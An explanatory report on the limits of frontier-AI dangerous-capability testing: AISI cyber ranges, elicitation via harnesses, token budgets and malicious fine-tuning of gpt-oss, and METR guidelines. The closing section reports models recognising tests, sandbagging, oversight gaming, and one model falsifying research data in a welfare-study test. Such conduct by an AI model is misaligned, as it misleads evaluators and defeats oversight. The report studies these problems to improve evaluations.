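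Neither study tests the assumption behind layered evaluation, that a model which does poorly on biology questions will also give novices little practical help. Both gave novices some of the strongest models available, which any sensible set of biology questions would have flagged. The results suggest that high scores overstate practical help, but in a screening test a false alarm is less harmful than a miss. To look for misses, researchers would have to give novices a model that had failed the question sets and see whether it helped them anyway.

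A test that overstates one model's capability can still cause a miss later, because a developer who learns that high scores don't mean much may dismiss the high scores of a later model whose help is real. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies were more cautious in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory trial suggests that those companies may have acted earlier than they needed to, but a developer that waited for proof of uplift would have needed a much larger trial than any published so far.

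### Short hacking challenges and a 32-step attack

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out the whole task itself, so testers don't need to recruit novices. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses both short and long tasks. The short tasks are mostly "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The long tasks take place in *cyber ranges*, simulated networks of many machines.

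One of these ranges, which AISI calls The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

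Scores on the easier challenges did not reveal this. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview scored about 95 percent on the easiest level and 85 percent on the next. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were in the same top group, but neither had completed the range.

Expert-level challenges did better. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores for four models, and the two that scored highest were the only ones to complete the attack.

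| Model | Expert-level challenges solved | 32-step attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts; 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10; a newer version 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not in this comparison | 0 of 10 |

The later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had nearly perfect scores on AISI's longest self-contained challenges by then, so those challenges could no longer distinguish them. The range might, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. If two models were equally capable, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 26 percent,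 so its average of 16 steps is more informative than its lack of successes.

Expert-level scores therefore ranked the models roughly correctly, but nobody could have used them to tell where on the scale a model becomes able to complete the attack. Suppose, for example, that each of 32 steps has the same, independent chance of success. A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps completes the whole attack about 3 percent of the time (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). At 96 percent per step it completes 27 percent of attacks, and at 98 percent it completes 52 percent. A small improvement on single steps, which could be mistaken for noise on a short test, can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so the numbers are only illustrative.

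The two kinds of test also allow different amounts of computing. For its comparisons over time, AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on each short challenge but allows up to 100 million on the range. A model that makes good use of a large token budget will look better on the range for that reason alone.

### When short challenges overstate ability

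AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) provides a more direct check by comparing two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models. GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.6 on the short challenges but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the 32-step attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short challenges but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the 32-step attack.

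For both models, the cheap test overstated the ability to carry out a long attack. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a specific hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. An outsider may find the second problem easier to fix with better software around the model, so a model that stalls for that reason should give its developer little reassurance.

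Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the same pattern, in which models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular is a security company that helped AISI build its advanced challenges, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but the pattern implies they overestimate it, because a model that solves single tasks but can't combine them is less dangerous than its scores suggest. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk if a model failed them but got past the same obstacles in a real network, where it might find another route. None of the models in AISI's published comparisons clearly did this, but AISI has mostly published range results for models that were already strong on the short challenges.

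Full attempts at the range are cheap enough that it is unclear why anyone would rely on the short tests. AISI estimates that one attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even with Opus, ten attempts would cost less than $1,000. Building a range is expensive, but once it exists, a developer could afford to use it as a screening test on many versions of a model. Biology has no equivalent test that can be repeated so cheaply.

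### The harder test is a proxy too

A simulated attack is closer to a real one than a puzzle is, but The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that realistic assessments now probably need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

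Failures on a range can be just as hard to interpret. AISI built another range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the test didn't measure how well it could attack that equipment. A newer version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

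AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (December 2026), AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

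Part of this success may be due to a mistake in the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and nobody was watching the network. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol still suggests a large gain between models. AISI's forecast also shows that people who build the tests and have seen earlier results can be badly wrong about the next model.

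### Predicting the expensive result from the cheap one

Researchers could estimate the results of expensive tests from scores on cheap ones if they knew how the two were related. Vaccaro and colleagues propose doing this for uplift trials. Researchers would use data from models that had already been through a trial to fit a regression, a formula that predicts a model's uplift from its scores on several benchmarks. For a minor new version, a developer would run a trial only if the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit or as a spot check.

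They also suggest a way to check safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same set of dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and accept a stand-in only if performance on it predicts performance on other tasks within a given degree of similarity. Their example of strong performance is an R² (the share of variation that the prediction accounts for) above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction. At 0.25, the typical error is only about 13 percent smaller than if researchers ignored the stand-in and always guessed the average. That may be good enough for choosing which tasks to study, but it is a low standard for a test that can end an investigation.

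Fitting the regression would also require uplift results for many individual models, which don't yet exist. The laboratory trial gives only one estimate for all its models combined, because participants could switch freely between models from three companies.

Researchers have tested a simpler form of prediction much more. Developers often run only part of a benchmark to save money, as the Feyospace project did, and use the result to estimate the full score. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of making this estimate on 19 benchmarks. Most of the methods use older models' answers to the full benchmark to calculate how results on a small subset of questions relate to results on the rest. A new model then answers only the subset, and the method predicts its full score.

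Many of these methods choose the subset carefully, but Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that choosing questions at random and fitting a regression to predict the missing answers beat most of them. This worked well when the new model resembled the older ones. When the new model was more accurate than any of the older ones, the predictions became much worse, and no existing method consistently beat the average score on a random sample of questions.

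This makes sense if nearly all the older models failed the hardest questions. Their results would then be little help in predicting which hard questions a stronger model will solve, and a formula that pulls a new model's score towards its predecessors' would put it too low. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt developed a method that uses the predictions but corrects them by the errors found on the sampled questions. It consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, but only modestly, and it also worked better for models similar to the old ones. A frontier developer is usually testing a model stronger than its predecessors, so this weakness affects the tests that matter most for safety.

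The plain average doesn't depend on older models, but it is imprecise. Suppose a model would get 25 percent on a full benchmark and the alert threshold is 20 percent. On a random sample of 50 questions, the model would score below the threshold by chance about one time in six. With 200 questions, this would happen about 4 percent of the time. A developer can reduce the risk by setting a lower threshold for the short version than for the full one, but this causes more false alarms.

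AISI's results with a subset of its tests are more encouraging. It compared the open-weight models with closed ones using 70 of its 96 short challenges. When it repeated the comparison with all 96 and more compute, each open model still matched the same closed models. But the open models were several months behind the frontier, and AISI had left out only about a quarter of the challenges.

### Capabilities that no question covers

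All these comparisons depend on having a cheap test for the capability being measured. The EU's Code of Practice lists capabilities that developers should consider, including hacking, evading human oversight, self-replication and automated AI research. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many questions in widely used benchmarks test each one.

Prandi and colleagues began with the benchmarks that five large developers reported using, chose five for their relevance to the Code, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total. Human annotators labelled a sample of 597 by the capabilities and tendencies that each question tested. The researchers then compared three AI models' labels with the human ones and used the model that agreed best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection.

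The model identified no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication and self-improvement, or automated AI research. It identified 5 on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 31 on hacking. More than 100,000 questions tested the tendency to state false things as fact, but many of these were factual questions included only because a wrong answer counted as stating a falsehood.

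These numbers are less exact than they look. The chosen model agreed well with the human annotators overall, but mostly on common categories. If only 31 questions in the collection concern hacking, a sample of 597 would probably contain none (the average would be about 0.1), so it could hardly show whether the model recognises them. Some large counts are also misleading. The model assigned about 9,500 questions to the ability to process images and other media, but Prandi and colleagues say that most only described something visual in words.

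A more important limit is the choice of benchmarks. The researchers left out coding tests, which are relevant to both hacking and AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their own survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as using them. They acknowledge that developers commission more specialised evaluations, often confidential, from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They found that a handful of popular general benchmarks provide almost no information about the most dangerous capabilities. That is a much narrower claim than saying that developers don't test for them.

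Counting questions is also a poor way to judge coverage. The Last Ones would count as a single item, yet it tests a model's ability to attack a network better than 31 multiple-choice questions would. Prandi and colleagues count 88 percent of the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, but nearly all of those test for false statements or social bias. Only 642 test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

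The narrow finding still matters for a scheme that uses general benchmarks to decide what happens next. Under the EU's Code, for example, light-weight benchmarks help decide whether a new model counts as similarly safe to an older one. If the benchmarks contain no questions on evading oversight, the two models could score the same even if only the new one can evade it.

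## How much more can a model do than its test score shows?

Even a test of the right ability can give too low a score. In ARC-AGI-3, one of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmarks, a model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The higher score also cost less to get, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

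The two harnesses differ in what the model can retain. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The other also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

OpenAI had already seen this effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the model scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

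For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result of 62.7 percent in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the gain is still large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. But the popular comparison credited Astra with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

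These scores don't show that Astra is dangerous. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The comparison is useful because the score rose by 37 points while the model and the test stayed the same. If a developer had set an alert threshold of 80 percent on a test like this, whether anyone investigated further would have depended on which harness the developer chose.

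ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its standard harness, which lets people compare different companies' models on equal terms. But a safety tester has a different purpose and should turn on both settings, because malicious users can too.

A score therefore describes a model along with its harness, its prompt, and the time and attempts that testers allow it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about ability without these details is only a claim about a test configuration. They audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2 percent of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Developers may document their safety tests better, but small shortfalls in the settings can add up. Suppose a test has nine settings, and each gets 95 percent of the performance that the best choice would. If the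 effects are independent, the model shows 0.95^9, or about 63 percent, of its ability. At 90 percent each, it shows about 39 percent. Real settings interact, and a good one can partly make up for a bad one.

### An early estimate

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure the gap. They collected published results on ways to improve a finished model, such as tools, better prompts, software that organises its work, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each gain into training compute. If an improvement raises the score of a model trained with compute C to a level that would otherwise have taken compute C′, the *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C.

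Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. The fine-tuning they required typically took less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

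Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often limited to particular tasks. One method of teaching models to follow instructions improved scores on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but it didn't improve scores on many other language tests. Developers now build many of these methods into their models before release, so the 2023 figures don't show how much an attacker could still gain. More recent studies have measured the remaining gains directly by testing the same model under different conditions.

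### Refusals, prompts and tools

A refusal can hide an ability completely. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested the larger one on long-form questions about creating biological threats (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

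Anyone with a model's weights and some skill can remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell almost to zero without harming its performance on general benchmarks. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it tests for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that rarely refuses. On some tests, removing refusals makes no difference. For example, gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks in Wallace and colleagues' study, so refusals had not lowered its score on them.

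Prompts can affect a model's score as much as refusals do, particularly if they contain information that the model would otherwise have to find. *RangeFactory* (2026) built 1,148 simulated networks and tested four models on them with three levels of information. The shortest prompt gave only an entry address and an objective. Adding a map of the network made a modest difference. Adding the target services, their known flaws and the necessary credentials substantially improved all four models' results, although the best model still failed on nearly half the networks.

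With the fullest prompt, part of the attacker's work is already done, so the improvement doesn't come only from drawing out what the model can do. An attacker who has bought stolen passwords could write such a prompt, but one starting from nothing could not. Testers have to decide which attacker they are worried about before they can say which score is right.

How much a tool helps also depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to web browsing and the removal of refusals. On hacking tasks, the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 percent.

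### More attempts

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026), contains some of the most systematic measurements of the gap. The researchers ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with a token budget well above the usual level, and let the models submit new answers after their first. They also calculated how well a model would do if it split the same budget among ten short attempts instead of making one long one.

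| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 (1 million to 10 million tokens) | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | 14.4 | 2.8 |
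| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The gains are averages in percentage points, and adding them across a row would exaggerate the total because they overlap. On HealthBench, giving the model more than 600 times the usual number of tokens for one long attempt barely raised the success rate, while ten fresh attempts raised it by 28 points. Larger budgets raised scores only a little on the two software benchmarks, partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. A developer that tried only one of these methods could easily conclude that a model had reached its limit when another method would have raised its score.

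Extra attempts are most useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when they told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. A hacker can usually get this kind of feedback by running the code, but someone working in a laboratory often can't.

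Even for a hacker, retrying may be impractical. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of their professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker might make that many tries when searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live network would probably attract attention.

### More computing time

In cybersecurity, the token budget has become a major reason models can do more than their test scores show. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a larger budget used to make little difference because models lost track of their work or got stuck. Since November 2025, newer models have made good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

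AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so the model would gain a little over 5 points with each. A developer that tested the model only at 2 million tokens might judge it to be well below a capability threshold it had already crossed.

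A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the gap in hours of human work. A model's *80 percent time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds four times out of five. On AISI's short hacking challenges, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation, since the longest challenge in the suite as of May 2026 took 12 hours.

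Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI knows that its usual 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do, but without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. With the limit removed, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at the one long challenge it had not solved reliably before. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but a score obtained under it can't rule out danger.

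The gap also seems to be growing. Among models released over about a year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was roughly 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a developer chose its alert threshold by studying older models and has kept the same token limit since, its tests now miss more of each new model's ability, and the same threshold leaves a smaller safety buffer.

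Large token budgets can be inexpensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking challenges that McFadyen and colleagues analysed would cost about $3,600. A developer could easily afford that for a major release, though perhaps not for hundreds of intermediate versions.

Testers can check whether a budget is large enough by seeing whether the score is still rising when the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

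rate of improvement = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The result is a rate, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40 percent at 25 million tokens and 43 percent at 50 million, the rate is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a rate below 1 point as a sign that the score has levelled off. All ten models they examined on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget were lower limits.

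A score that has levelled off is weaker evidence of a model's limit than it seems, because the harness may be restricting the model. McFadyen and colleagues used one fairly simple harness throughout and warn that another might produce larger gains.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, and it rises again when testers pay for long runs that fail anyway. The most economical budget is the one between these extremes where cost per success is lowest. But an attacker who needs only one success, and values it highly, might spend far more.

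### The worst case for gpt-oss

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can train the model further. Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

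For biology, OpenAI researchers gave the larger gpt-oss model a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on existing question sets and the company's own data. They also used another model to insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, blocked websites that contained the solutions, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

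The model improved substantially on many biology tests, though it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the main biology tests and lower on the rest. Its score on the professional hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it solved simulated networks only when the researchers gave it hints. The researchers also tried several other methods, such as having the model propose possible next steps and pick the best, but none added more than four points.

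OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High capability threshold in both areas. Its Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the fine-tuned gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company released the weights.

This was a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. The extra training improved hacking only slightly because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to carry out tasks, which left less to improve. Further training may therefore raise scores less for models whose developers have already trained them heavily, even as the gain from larger token budgets grows.

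The study still can't establish a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues used a simple harness and small training sets that contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also didn't restore the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. An attacker can apply methods invented after August 2025 to the same weights, and the study couldn't test those. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use.

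### Which failures should count?

Few developers could repeat the gpt-oss study for every version of a model. METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation describe how to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without doing all of that work. Testers start with a version of the model that can follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best harness available. They run it on practice tasks, study why it fails, and fix what they can before the final test.

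METR divides the failures by how easy they are to fix. A *spurious* failure has little to do with ability, and a small amount of training or a simple software fix would prevent it on almost any task. Examples include refusals, a harness that accidentally cuts off part of the instructions, and a model that submits an unchecked answer while most of its token budget is unused. o4-mini's tendency to stop and ask for confirmation on CyberGym would also count.

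A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR calls a failure a *tradeoff* when a fix would help on one kind of task but might hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step very carefully may run out of tokens, but training it to check less might cause more mistakes elsewhere.

If the final test has a spurious failure, METR lets testers fix the problem and run the task again, help the model past the obstacle and let it continue, or count the run as a success. Testers should make a serious effort to fix real failures during practice, but any that remain count as failures in the final score. They can either treat tradeoffs as spurious or fix at least the five most important kinds of failure during practice and accept the rest.

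Crediting runs that failed for spurious reasons can produce a much higher score than repeating them. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 50 runs, fails 15 for spurious reasons and fails 25 for real ones. Its raw score is 20 percent. If testers credit the 15 spurious failures as successes, the score rises to 50 percent. If they instead fix the problems and repeat those runs, and the model succeeds as often as it did in the other 35, the score will be about 29 percent.

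Counting the failures as successes probably overstates this model's ability, but it costs almost nothing. A developer with an alert threshold of 60 percent could do this and still conclude that the model was below it. With a threshold of 40 percent, it would be worth paying to repeat the 15 runs.

A developer that wanted a low score could report its model's spurious failures as real. METR therefore asks testers to explain every failed run, so an outsider can check the explanations against the records. It also warns testers not to exclude or repeat runs to lower the total.

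The categories can be hard to apply. METR counts giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, because a little training should correct it. But gpt-oss often gave up too soon on hacking tasks, even after OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of them. The training may have been unsuitable, or the habit may be harder to fix than METR expected. METR says it had not tested its categories experimentally and calls its recommendations informed guesses.

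### Can testers try too hard?

If testers remove every refusal and give the model perfect feedback and unlimited time, they may measure capabilities that no real attacker could draw out. Most criminals can't match the training methods that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. A developer that assumed they could might restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

One approach is for testers to work as hard as a particular attacker would to draw out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that ties elicitation to the resources of the attackers it considers. The reviewers gave the policy 75 percent on this point and wanted more detail about those resources. Without that detail, a developer could justify a weak test by assuming that attackers have few resources.

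The objection is much stronger against expensive fine-tuning than against large token budgets. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's simulated networks by up to 59 percent, and that this required no particular technical skill from the operator. As the price of tokens falls, more people will be able to afford such a budget.

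Some of the exaggeration comes from testing on undefended targets, such as AISI's ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers had success rates of 41 to 100 percent on undefended networks. Adding an AI defender stopped one attack before any of the 15 machines was compromised. In another attack, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent and tripled the time the attacker needed.

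Cutting the model's token budget would be a poor substitute for adding a defender. It would lower the score without measuring how well the model performs against defences, and it would understate what the model could do to the many poorly protected networks.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, which shows both what people with few resources could do with the model and what a well-funded group could do. Under METR's guidelines, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, but they don't have to rule out that another team could do so by trying a hundred different strategies.

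A developer deciding which safeguards a model needs can reasonably match the testing effort to that of a realistic attacker. In a screening test, where a miss is worse than a false alarm, it is safer to assume a capable attacker. Extra effort is most justified for open-weight models, because the developer must consider everyone who might download the weights, including people who will have better tools than any tester has today.

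## What if a model performs worse because it is being tested?

Larger budgets and better harnesses raise a model's score only if the model is trying. If a capable model recognises a test and holds back, it can fail every time, however often testers repeat the test.

A model may recognise a test, behave differently because of it, or underperform on purpose (sandbagging). These are separate, and evidence of one is only weak evidence of another. For example, a model may notice that a hacking task looks artificial and still attempt it as usual. It may also behave differently without doing any worse, for example by following rules more carefully because it expects someone to check.

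OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly distinguishes *metagaming*, a model's reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it, from *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

### Why layers make the problem worse

In a layered scheme, a sandbagging model can avoid in-depth testing by doing badly on the screening test. If the developer tested every model in depth, experts would at least have time to become suspicious.

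The usual remedies for low scores don't help much when a model is sandbagging. A safety buffer can absorb ordinary under-elicitation, because a model in a mediocre harness typically loses only part of its performance. But a sandbagging model can score as low as a much weaker one, so no alert threshold will catch it without also flagging the weak models. Running more attempts doesn't help either, because the rule of three assumes that the model really tried each time. Comparing the model with an older version may also show no change.

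If a model performs worse on the initial tests because it is being tested, something else might still trigger in-depth testing, such as a large increase in training compute. But if the model also performs worse on the in-depth tests, both layers miss the dangerous capability for the same reason, and the second layer adds little.

### How often do models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 records of tests and 333 records of real conversations and coding sessions. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance.

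The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

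Li and colleagues treat models' ability to recognise tests when asked as an upper limit on what they would notice unasked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. On an earlier benchmark that they describe, models reached AUROC values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. In-depth tests often involve such tasks, so they may be no harder to recognise than multiple-choice questions.

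To find out how often models bring up tests without being prompted, developers and outside evaluators search the reasoning that the models write before answering.

| Model | Setting | Share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research's scheming tests | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's measurements during training | Rose from 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues |
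| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| Several models | The real coding work behind the simulation | 0.76% | OpenAI |

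The settings differ too much to compare, say, Sonnet 4.5 with Astra, but within each setting the rate rose from the older model to the newer one or during training. Developers don't have to teach this. Li and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about its graders during training meant only to improve its capabilities. The trend has since continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

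A model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't reason before answering mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but Apollo found no clear sign that they behaved as though they were unaware of being tested.

Most of these figures come from tests of how a model behaves, where recognition matters because the model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. In a capability test, a model can recognize the test and still perform as well as it can. A high rate of recognition therefore doesn't show that capability scores are too low.

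### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model can perform worse because it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity that represents being in a test, which changed the models' safety-related behavior. It is harder to determine how much recognizing a test affects the results of any particular one.

In one of Apollo's tests, a model did simulated research on the welfare of AI models and had a chance to falsify the data. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified it in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo had only three days for testing and often saw Astra mention that it was in a test, so it concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment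 of a frontier model for the same reason.

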